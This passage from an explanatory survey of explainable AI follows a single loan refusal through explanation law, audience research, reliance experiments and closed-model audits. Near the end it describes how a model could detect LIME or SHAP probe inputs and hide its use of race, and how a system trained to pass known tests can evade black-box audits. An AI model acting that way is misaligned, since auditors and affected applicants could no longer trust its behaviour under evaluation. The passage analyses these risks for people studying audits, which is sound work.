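The two approved comparisons give different main reasons, so the bank could probably defend either of the original lists. The list headed by debt has the same order as the comparison with all applicants. The list headed by the missed payment has the same main reason as the comparison with applicants who only just passed. The second list is riskier, because the applicant would have got the loan without her high debt and could argue that the bank had left out a principal reason. The comments do not settle what happens when an accepted method omits such a factor.

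They also assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard that awards points line by line. Shapley values split the 30 points shared by debt and the missed payment, but the bank could assign all 30 to the missed payment. In a comparison with all applicants, the missed payment would then account for 22.5 points and debt for 10, which reverses their order.

In the EU, the list that omits debt would fail, because the applicant could not tell from it that the bank had used her debt. The other list names all three facts, but the scores alone do not explain the procedure. In particular, they do not show that the missed payment counted only because her debt was high. The bank could do better without any scores or baseline:

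> We refused your application because you have high debt and have missed a payment. Neither alone would have led to a refusal. Your short time in your job raised your risk score but did not change the result.

Every statement in this letter is true of the formula, and the letter would probably satisfy both regimes, though neither clearly requires it. The CJEU only suggested that information about changes might be sufficient. It did not specify how many changes a company must describe, so a bank might mention only the missed payment, which the applicant cannot undo.

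### Lawful notices that do not help

The US notice could lawfully be much shorter, such as "Amount of debt. Payment history. Length of employment." A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Under the comments, a lender may also give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

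Someone who received the short notice could not tell that clearing her debt would be enough. She might instead stay in her job for another two years, reapply with a score of 60, and be refused again. If the bank had used a credit score from an outside agency, federal law would also require the notice to list the factors that had lowered that score. She would then have two lists, only one of which gave the bank's reasons.

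Defenders of such notices can reply that the notices have more important purposes than giving advice. If the applicant has never missed a payment, the words "payment history" are enough to alert her to a mistake in her records. A lender that must name the factors it scored will also find it harder to hide an unlawful one. Applicants are more likely to read a short list, and lenders are free to add to it.

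This reply is convincing about mistakes, which a person can often recognise from a few words. It is less convincing about discrimination, because one applicant cannot see how the bank treated others. It does little to justify leaving out how a factor affected the decision, because "too much debt" is hardly longer than "amount of debt". The EU standard is stricter because the explanation must enable a person to contest the decision. But neither the GDPR nor Regulation B requires a bank to test whether readers understand its letters.

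## From 2019: fitting the explanation to its audience

A bank can send an accurate, lawful letter that still doesn't tell the applicant what she wanted to know. Most researchers who developed extraction methods gave this problem little thought. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that they relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. He surveyed more than 250 publications from those fields. His paper appeared in a journal in 2019 and helped make presentation a research topic of its own.

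In a talk abstract printed in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), Miller drew on the software designer Alan Cooper's argument that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for themselves. Miller thought explanations could have the same problem, since the experts who best understand a model are not well suited to judge what helps a lay person.

### Why this and not that

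Miller's main finding is that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had expected. He calls the event that happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

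A foil also makes the answer shorter. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle" need only mention the animal's eight legs, not its eyes or wings.

Miller cites three types of contrast from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, and the refused applicant could ask a question of each type:

- Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? She has high debt and a missed payment, and the model refuses only people with both.
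- Why did you refuse me but approve my colleague, who also has high debt and a new job? She has missed a payment and he hasn't, so she scores 70 and he scores 40.
- Why did you refuse me now, when you approved me last year? Last year she had the same missed payment and a short job tenure, but her debt was low and she scored 20.

The main reason is different each time, although the formula is the same. A list of scores also includes a comparison, because someone chose the baseline. If Miller is right, the bank should choose its comparison based on the applicant's question.

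But she will probably just ask, "Why did you refuse me?" *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a later paper that formalizes these ideas, notes that the foil is often implicit. Miller suggests asking people for it or inferring it from what they would find abnormal, but a bank that sends a standard letter has to guess.

Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that every question has an unstated foil. They think people sometimes want the whole chain of causes, usually out of curiosity. A developer tracing a fault may want it too.

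### A few causes, in conversation

People seldom expect an explanation to list every cause. According to Miller, they pick one or two from a possibly infinite number, and their biases influence the choice. An explanation of the refusal can therefore leave out job tenure, which did not affect the outcome. Leaving out debt instead would make the explanation just as short, but it would hide something the applicant could change.

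Miller also reports that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. The bank could convert its Shapley values into percentages and tell the applicant that debt accounted for 58% of the gap between her score and the baseline, or it could tell her that people like her often default. Neither statement gives her a cause. The bank can truthfully say that her debt raised her score, but the formula doesn't include the reason indebted people default. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, a writer who wants to add that reason has to find it elsewhere.

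Finally, explanation is social. The person explaining relies on beliefs about what the other person already knows, and the two may go back and forth. Miller illustrates this in a set of slides with a dialogue protocol that he, Madumal and others published in 2019. After one party asks a question and the other explains, the questioner can accept the explanation, ask something further or dispute it. The explainer can then concede or reply with a counter-argument. In such a dialogue, unlike with a printed list of scores, an applicant could dispute the missed payment and might get the bank to correct its records.

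Most of this research is about people explaining everyday events to each other. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to machines and will therefore expect the same kind of explanations from machines as from people. That is a reason to expect his findings to apply to AI systems, but researchers still have to test this.

### What the reader brings

Miller describes what people in general want, while Langer and colleagues ask why the same information works for one reader and not another. They begin with the many kinds of information besides counterfactuals. Mechanistic information describes how a process works, such as the steps of the loan formula. Teleological information gives a purpose, such as limiting the bank's losses. The right kind depends on the task. In a study they cite, people rated mechanistic information more useful for naming a cause and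 teleological information more useful for naming a function.

Format is a separate choice. A text explanation can be a letter, a rule, a trace of the program's steps or its source code, and an explanation can also be a chart, image or animation. The bank could present the same counterfactual as a sentence or as an interactive chart. Langer and colleagues add that information varies in accuracy, completeness, complexity and how much of it is new to the reader.

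They then list conditions that strengthen or weaken the link between information and understanding. Background knowledge is the most obvious, but a reader's purpose matters too. A novice who wants to learn a system may welcome detail, while an experienced user with a job to finish may reject a system that provides more detail than necessary.

Time pressure, a heavy workload and stress can reduce what a person takes in. A loan officer with a long queue may learn less from a page than she would on a quiet afternoon, so a laboratory test may not predict how well the page works at her desk. People are also more likely to want reasons for a decision that goes against them. Langer and colleagues cite a study by Kizilcec in which explanations changed how fair people thought a process was only when the result violated their expectations.

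A reader's goals also affect what she needs to see. Langer and colleagues expect people affected by a system to care mostly about fairness to individuals, which calls for local explanations. They expect regulators to care about fairness in general, which calls for global explanations.

Their distinction between whether a model is fair and whether people can tell also helps identify what to fix. The bank needs a better explanation if people cannot tell, and a better model if they can tell that the current one is unfair.

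### Three remedies for expert-only output

Readable models and post-hoc methods tend to produce output that only experts can interpret. Langer and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

One approach is to combine methods, so that different readers can find something they understand. The bank could provide Shapley values, counterfactuals and examples of similar customers. It would have to say which question each answers, or readers might think the differing figures are mistakes.

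Another approach is to make the explanation interactive, so that a person can ask for more depth or a different format. On an interactive page, the applicant could change each fact and see how her score changed. But she would have to think of the right changes to try, and the bank might worry that people would use the page to game the model. Langer and colleagues found in 2021 that fully interactive approaches were still rare.

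The third is a human facilitator, such as the developer who explains a model to a regulator. A good facilitator notices confusion and can answer unexpected questions, but her mistakes pass to everyone she advises. If she works for the bank, she may also share its interest in keeping customers from complaining.

### One refusal, four versions

The bank could present the same refusal to four readers as follows.

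| Reader | Version |
|---|---|
| Applicant | We refused your application because you have high debt and have missed a payment. Without either one of these, we would have approved it. A longer time in your job would not have been enough. |
| Loan officer | Score 70; refusal starts at 50. Without the missed payment the score would be 40, and without the high debt 20. Check both records. The model has no information on why she missed the payment. |
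| Developer | D = 1, S = 1, M = 1. Score = 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70. Attached: model version, data sources, and scores for all eight kinds of applicant. |
| Regulator | The model uses debt, job tenure and missed payments, and refuses only applicants with both high debt and a missed payment. Attached: refusal rates for different groups of applicants, and the name of the manager responsible. |

The applicant's version leaves out the formula, the score and the cut-off, and adds the changes that would have got her the loan. She can act on it, but she can check only the facts about her. Without the figures, she cannot see that clearing the debt would put her much further below the cut-off than removing the missed payment would.

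The loan officer gets the score back, along with a reminder of what the model leaves out, because her job is to decide whether to overrule the model. She does not see how the score is calculated. In every refusal she reads, removing the missed payment lowers the score by 30, so she may assume that it always does. It doesn't for low-debt applicants, but they never appear among the refusals.

The bank shows the developer every step, without the advice or the plain language. She can confirm that the program added 30 points as designed, but not whether 30 is a sensible number. If the model were a neural network, she would have no such sum to check and would need an attribution with its baseline stated.

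The regulator's version adds refusal rates, which nobody could calculate from the formula alone because they also depend on who applies. But it leaves out individual cases, so it would not reveal the error if the bank had recorded the applicant's missed payment by mistake.

### Who received explanations

In practice, organisations mostly produced explanations for developers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them. The explanations most often went to engineers, who used them to debug models. In the eight deployed uses the paper lists, explanations went to engineers in five and to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three, but never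 to the people affected by the decisions.

One organisation supplied Shapley values to financial institutions that assessed credit risk. Risk analysts reviewed them before a model's launch, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions. The explanations were percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The organisation hoped to show explanations to customers eventually but had not done so. By Miller's standards it had more work to do, because the explanations gave a percentage where people want a cause and did not say what the customer was being compared with.

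An insurance organisation wanted to show drivers how it had priced people similar to them. It used a method that finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The calculation was too slow, and the examples it found were often outliers that influenced everybody's price, rather than people similar to the driver.

Other obstacles were harder to fix with faster computers. Realistic counterfactuals were difficult to find, and some explanations risked revealing private data. Organisations also treated the judgement of experts such as loan officers as the standard of correctness, and explanations often conflicted with it. The credit-risk organisation found that LIME gave results that did not match human intuition. An organisation that shows customers only the explanations its experts find sensible is choosing them for their plausibility.

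Bhatt and colleagues did not interview a random sample. Most of the organisations that had used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they may have been unusually interested in explanation. That makes the absence of customers more surprising. The Partnership then helped to organise a workshop on the problem. The resulting paper, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), again found that explanations were not serving people outside the organisations that made them.

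Calderon and Reichart found a related pattern in published research. They retrieved more than 14,000 papers and used a language model to select about 2,000 on the interpretability of language systems and to classify their methods. The model's labels agreed with those of human experts over 90% of the time. Developers of language systems often studied internal components, but researchers in other fields rarely did and favoured SHAP and LIME. Calderon and Reichart attributed this preference to convenient software. If so, the popularity of these methods is weak evidence that their explanations suit the people who read them.

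The fields also chose different methods, as one would expect from their different questions. For example, neuroscientists compare a model's internal representations with brain activity, while social scientists group representations to track opinions about vaccines. After large language models arrived, the number of papers doubled, and nearly half of those from other fields included explanations in ordinary language. These are easier to read than scores, but we cannot tell from a count of papers whether the explanations are true or whether anyone outside research received them.

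### Building systems for several audiences

If one refusal is explained in four versions, someone has to keep them consistent. In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) proposed separating the content of an explanation from its delivery. Their framework is intended for machines such as self-driving cars. It monitors the system, detects when someone needs an explanation, and builds one in an intermediate form. A separate step then uses a "recipient model" to choose the format and level of detail for an engineer or a passenger. The framework can update that model based on follow-up questions.

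More recent work tries to specify the audience before anyone builds the system. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand a given matter, in a given context and with a given goal. For the bank, the representative might be an applicant with no financial training, the matter her refusal, the context a letter she reads at home, and the goal deciding whether to contest it. A developer who has to specify all four must say whom the system is explainable to. The paper also proposes requiring explanations to be correct, since a false account might otherwise qualify if it left someone feeling better informed.

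*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software design with separate services for the user interface, the explanations, the model and the data, and a fifth component that coordinates them and controls access. Developers, auditors and other groups can have their own interfaces while sharing the other services. Developers get full access to the model, and end users get a curated selection. The design calls for records of which model version and data produced each explanation, so that an auditor can reconstruct it later. It also calls for quick responses, because a delay of more than about a second interrupts people's thinking.

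The team built a working example for models that handle images and text, which shows that the design is feasible but not that it helps readers understand more. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes a similar pattern, "shared evidence with audience-specific views", and states that its two hypothetical cases do not establish that the pattern works.

### When tailoring becomes persuasion

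A presenter who knows a reader well can also use that knowledge to influence her. Miller acknowledges that the two may have different goals, and that a presenter who wants the reader's trust could in some cases see convincing her as more important than conveying the true cause. The explanation would then be closer to what he calls a justification, which argues that a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

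Zhu and colleagues warn that personalisation can become persuasion or surveillance. The surveillance can be well meant. For example, Blumreiter and colleagues suggest that a system could watch a user's facial expressions to check whether an explanation had satisfied the user.

Suppose the bank tests several letters and finds that people complain least when the letter mentions only the missed payment. It could send that version to the applicants most likely to complain, and every sentence in it would be true.

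Zhu and colleagues reply that the recipient affects what counts as adequate understanding, but not what is true. A simplification must preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use. The bank's letter fails this test because it leaves out one of the two things that would have changed the result, and the applicant will use the letter to decide what to do next.

Defenders of tailoring can also point out that every explanation suits some audience. The full formula suits engineers, and any shorter version leaves things out. A bank that refuses to adapt its letters is still choosing what to tell customers, and it probably chooses less well than a bank that adapts them.

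These replies justify adapting explanations, but they don't stop a bank from adapting them in its own interest. Shared evidence helps only if someone outside the bank can compare the letter with it. How the bank measures success also matters a lot. If it counts complaints or asks people how much they trust it, it will end up with persuasive letters. A letter that omits the debt will score badly if the bank instead asks applicants which changes would have got them the loan and checks their answers against the model.

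## From 2020: what readers understand and decide

Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant the Shapley values for her score, measured against an applicant with none of her problems: 35 points for debt, 15 for the missed payment and 10 for short tenure. To find out whether she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she subtracts 15 from her score of 70, gets 55, and concludes that the bank would still have refused her. Without the missed payment, she would actually have scored 40 and got the loan.

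She drew the wrong inference from a correct explanation, because removing the missed payment would take 30 points off her score, not 15. She could be refused the loan again because of this mistake. If the bank had recorded the missed payment in error, she would see no point in disputing it, and a loan officer who did the same subtraction would see no reason to check the record.

Subtraction sometimes works, which makes the mistake hard to detect. For job tenure it gives the correct score, 60. For debt it gives 35 instead of 20, but the bank would approve her at either score. A researcher who asked her only whether she would have got the loan without the debt, or with a longer tenure, would conclude that she had understood the explanation.

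### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Professionals misread explanations too. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists using interpretability tools trusted the output too readily and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked at how such misreadings arise. They interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had given an applicant, Alex, a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of that score, one at a time: a chart of Shapley values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if only one input changed.

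For each explanation, the researchers asked which three inputs mattered most, whether a particular input raised or lowered the score, which way the score would move if that input increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation answers all four questions.

Participants generally read the displayed information correctly. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed, and worked one out from a guess about how the method operated. Four thought a negative Shapley value showed which way Alex should change the input. Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine ranked the inputs by the size or shape of the curves and expected the curves to hold for other applicants. The loan applicant's subtraction is the same kind of error. Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky" because a reader can't judge what follows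 from an explanation without knowing details that it hides.

One remedy for output that only experts can understand is to combine several methods, so the researchers next showed all three explanations together. Participants then had everything they needed, but they tended to settle on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation did not reliably correct them either, and it never pointed out that the first explanation could not have answered the question.

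The researchers therefore built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that compares each question with a list of what the current explanation can support. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the reader why and shows one that can. In an online experiment, 316 people studied either Shapley values or curves for two applicants. Some had only the explanation and a short note about it, some had a chatbot that only pointed out limits, and some had the full chatbot.

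Without the chatbot, everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Support beforehand | Shapley values: answerable questions | Shapley values: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
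| Chatbot that points out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot groups' scores rose on the answerable questions about Shapley values. Those scores would have fallen if the chatbots had simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. Extra practice might still explain the improvement, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10, and no group used an ordinary chatbot for the same length of time. Even with the best support, people missed more than a third of the limits.

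### Four outcomes

Researchers who report that an explanation "worked" may mean any of four things.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of whether the explanation is useful or detailed enough | The applicant is pleased with the letter |
| Felt understanding | Ratings of how well people think they understand | She is sure she knows why the bank refused her |
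| Tested understanding | Questions with known answers | She can tell that she would have got the loan without the missed payment |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether people follow right advice and override wrong advice | The loan officer overrules the refusal if the missed payment is a recording error, and otherwise lets it stand |

The applicant who subtracted 15 from 70 could do well on the first two but fail the third. A loan officer who passed the third could still fail the fourth because she was too busy to check the record.

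In the Explanation Navigator experiment, people whose chatbot only pointed out the limits of the Shapley values understood the explanation better than people without a chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. Although the full chatbot more than doubled the share of limits that people recognised, the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand.

A greater sense of understanding can also accompany worse decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a chatbot that explained an AI's advice. People's greater sense of understanding and greater trust partly accounted for their increased reliance on wrong advice. Those who trusted the system more followed it more often and were less likely to keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

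Many studies measure only people's trust in an AI system, which is an attitude and can differ from whether they rely on it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires and the other 30 with interviews and observation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway.

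To measure appropriate reliance on an AI, researchers have to count two errors separately: over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough. If a loan model is right for 90% of applicants, an officer who accepts every recommendation will also be right 90% of the time, without judging any of the cases. Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Seven reported that their interventions, which included explanations, improved it, five reported harm, and six reported no clear effect.

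In 20 of the 22 studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which let researchers see who changed their mind. The results may not apply to a loan officer, who may see the AI's score before forming an opinion.

### Prediction first, explanation second

An explanation usually comes with a prediction, and people may benefit from the prediction alone. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The AI's recommendations improved participants' accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

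Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect hospital clinicians from a deliberately biased model when they diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. The model's predictions made the diagnoses less accurate, and explanations that could have exposed the bias did not significantly reduce the harm. The students whom Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2016 did notice that a classifier was using snow to recognise wolves, but spotting that error takes no special expertise.

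Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects within a single decision. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one missing panel to work out. For each puzzle, the student first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a short text by an older language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or a heat map for a specialised image network. Students also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

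| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students' accuracy rose when they saw the prediction, but their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. The explanation also did not help students catch the AI's mistakes. In the analysed cases where the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers was 33.67% both before and after the explanation.

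The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Students who had already answered twice may also have been reluctant to change again. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. That figure was a rough average of two different systems and matched neither, since one was right on 87.9% of its test puzzles and the other on 10 of 16.

A second experiment avoided the repeated answers by giving each of 100 students only one kind of help. Students who solved puzzles alone got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer, with or without an explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option, got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences between the kinds of help were not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time, so most students would have done about as well by copying its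 answers.

A third experiment had a different result. Eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also read an explanation by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%. Students got 55.5% with explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, and 47.0% with probabilities. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones, although the students still failed to correct more than half of the wrong ones. Each group had 20 students, so the result needs repeating. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, so one of them is probably a mistake.

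An argument for an answer helped these students, but it may have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" in this sense, without assuming it is faithful. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared answers from a fictitious language model. Adding an explanation made people more likely to rely on the answer whether it was right or wrong. It also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

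The two results conflict less than they seem to. A reader can sometimes find the flaw in a logical argument by thinking about it, but she can't spot a false fact in a fluent paragraph unless she already knows the correct one.

### Pooling the experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis of how well people classified cases. Each result was expressed as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within them. People who had an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than those with no help by 0.52, and better than those who saw only the prediction by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

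If performance follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with an explanation would outperform a randomly chosen person without one about 53% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups. Explanations added a statistically insignificant 0.05 in low-risk studies and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall advantage fell to 0.07 and the interval included zero. The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation. Feature attributions added 0.11, examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02. All these figures concern accuracy and do not measure whether explanations helped people contest a decision or learn from it.

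Other meta-analyses compare people and AI working together with either working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, made the same comparison for generative AI, using a largely new set of 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35.

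In the newer analysis, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. This seems to conflict with Haag's result, but it is weaker evidence about explanations because it compares different experiments, which may also have had different tasks or better AI. Haag compared groups within the same study. *AutoAnalysis* also used AI agents for searching and data extraction, with human checks on samples of only 30 papers at each step.

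### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because studies use different comparisons. A prediction with an explanation looks very useful compared with no help, but the benefit may come from the prediction itself. To measure what the explanation adds, a study needs a comparison group that sees the prediction without the explanation.

The AI's accuracy matters as well. In the Cohen experiments, the accuracy of people working with an AI was

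a × g + (1 − a) × r

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, g is the share of its right answers that people accept, and r is the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. Students who read the language model's explanations on the LSAT accepted 89.2% of right answers and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, that gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or 72.5%, well above the AI alone.

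If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, they would have scored 85%, which is worse than if they had copied it. They would probably have trusted a better system more, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how the same explanation could count as a success in one experiment and a failure in another. The example also fits the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found gains where people were better than the AI and losses where they were worse.

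Another reason is that checking takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and tested this by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. They helped less when verifying the answer took about as much work as solving the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

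This may partly explain the difference between Cohen and colleagues' tasks. A student can check a written argument about a logic question line by line, but she has to go back to the shapes and almost solve a visual puzzle again to check a written account of it. The researchers similarly suggest that words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot settle this, because the models and the quality of the explanations also differed.

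A harder task therefore gives people more reason to use an explanation, but if the task is so hard that they have no idea what a right answer looks like, they cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with links to sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves, though only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The links and the contradictions both gave readers something they could check. By the same reasoning, the date of a missed payment is more useful to a loan officer than its 15 points, because she can look up the date quickly but would need the formula to check the points.

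Few studies have tested whether experts do better. Only 2 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed involved people with relevant expertise. The data scientists and clinicians in the earlier studies still had trouble, perhaps because the task takes two kinds of knowledge. A reader has to know the subject well enough to see that an answer is wrong, and know the explanation method well enough to see what conclusions its output supports. Doctors may not know enough about the method, and data scientists may not know enough about the subject.

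People might acquire both kinds of knowledge with practice, but most experiments give them no chance to. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on whether their answers were right. When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they received both, the combination did better by 0.30, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no benefit.

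Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people with and without it, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Even if feedback is what makes explanations useful, it is hard to provide in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an approved customer repays and never learns whether a refused customer would have repaid.

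## From 2020: closed models and what outsiders can reach

Most people who use the strongest language models can't examine them the way a bank can examine its own credit model, because the companies that train these models keep them on their own servers. OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2020 it offered its successor, GPT-3, only through an interface. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back.

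Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers who let outsiders audit such models had mostly given them black-box access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), competition is making companies even more restrictive, although a few, such as DeepSeek, are more open. A company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers and the public see only what the system does.

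### What each level allows

With outputs alone, an analyst can still run LIME, estimate Shapley values or search for counterfactuals. She can't compute gradients or study the system's parts separately. Many chatbots, for example, pass prompts and answers through filters, so when a chatbot refuses a request, she may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter caused the refusal.

Grey-box access may include the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. CafGa needs ten responses to each shortened prompt to estimate how often a model answers "no". If the company revealed the model's probability of that answer, one request per prompt could give a more precise figure. Logs, another form of grey-box evidence, can show which instructions and documents the model had received when it gave a bad answer, but not how it processed them.

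Auditors with access to a model's weights and activations can use integrated gradients and methods that look for concepts inside the network. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If she sees only outputs, she can only try examples, and finding no pandering proves little. Access to activations also lets her test whether a classifier can infer the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier could, the model would have nothing to base its pandering on. She can try only some classifiers, so their failure is stronger evidence than finding no pandering in the outputs, but it is still not conclusive.

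Even full access to a model's weights may not reveal where a behaviour came from. To trace it, an analyst needs documents such as the training data, records of design decisions and results of internal tests. But the system a company describes in its documents may differ from the one it runs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access, which produces evidence about the actual system, as the minimum for an informative audit.

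### The loan with only a decision

Suppose an outsider can send the bank made-up applications but sees only "granted" or "refused". She counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and compares the refused applicant with someone who has no problems. The difference is one point, to be divided among the refused applicant's problems.

She adds the three facts in each of the six possible orders. The decision changes only when both high debt and the missed payment are present, so whichever of the two she adds later gets the whole point. Each is added later in three of the orders, so each averages 0.5. Job tenure never changes the decision, so it gets 0.

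| What the outsider sees | Debt | Missed payment | Short tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 35 points (58%) | 15 points (25%) | 10 points (17%) |
| Decision only | 0.5 (50%) | 0.5 (50%) | 0 (0%) |

The second row correctly describes the decision, which job tenure did not affect. But tenure added 10 points to the score, and she could never discover this by sending more applications. The bank could raise the tenure penalty from 10 points to 19 without changing any decision. In the second row, debt also no longer ranks above the missed payment, because its 20 points alone are never enough for a refusal.

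If the bank lowered its cut-off from 50 to 40, the hidden points would start to matter, because the bank would begin refusing people with high debt and a short job tenure who had never missed a payment. An outsider could predict this from the scores but not from the decisions alone.

Access to the scores would also let outsiders work out the bank's whole formula, which the bank might not want. There are only eight kinds of applicant, so eight scores are enough.

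### What black-box audits miss

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access. A language model can receive far more prompts than anyone can try, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to test. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Explanation methods are open to the same kind of manipulation. LIME and Kernel SHAP send a model altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. A dishonest bank could build a model that uses race to decide on real applications but ignores race when it detects such inputs, so that race never appears in the explanation.

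Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods, and that anyone who wants closer scrutiny has to provide more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives three arguments for black-box audits: they work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks, and are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

That guarantee is too strong if a system can recognise a test. Even without deception, an account can match a system's behaviour but not its reasons, as in the loan example, where job tenure was hidden. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one calls black-box access necessary and the other calls it insufficient.

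White-box access gives an auditor more methods to choose from, but she still has to test them, because more access does not make an explanation true. Guided backpropagation, for example, uses the model's weights and still failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

### Why developers restrict access

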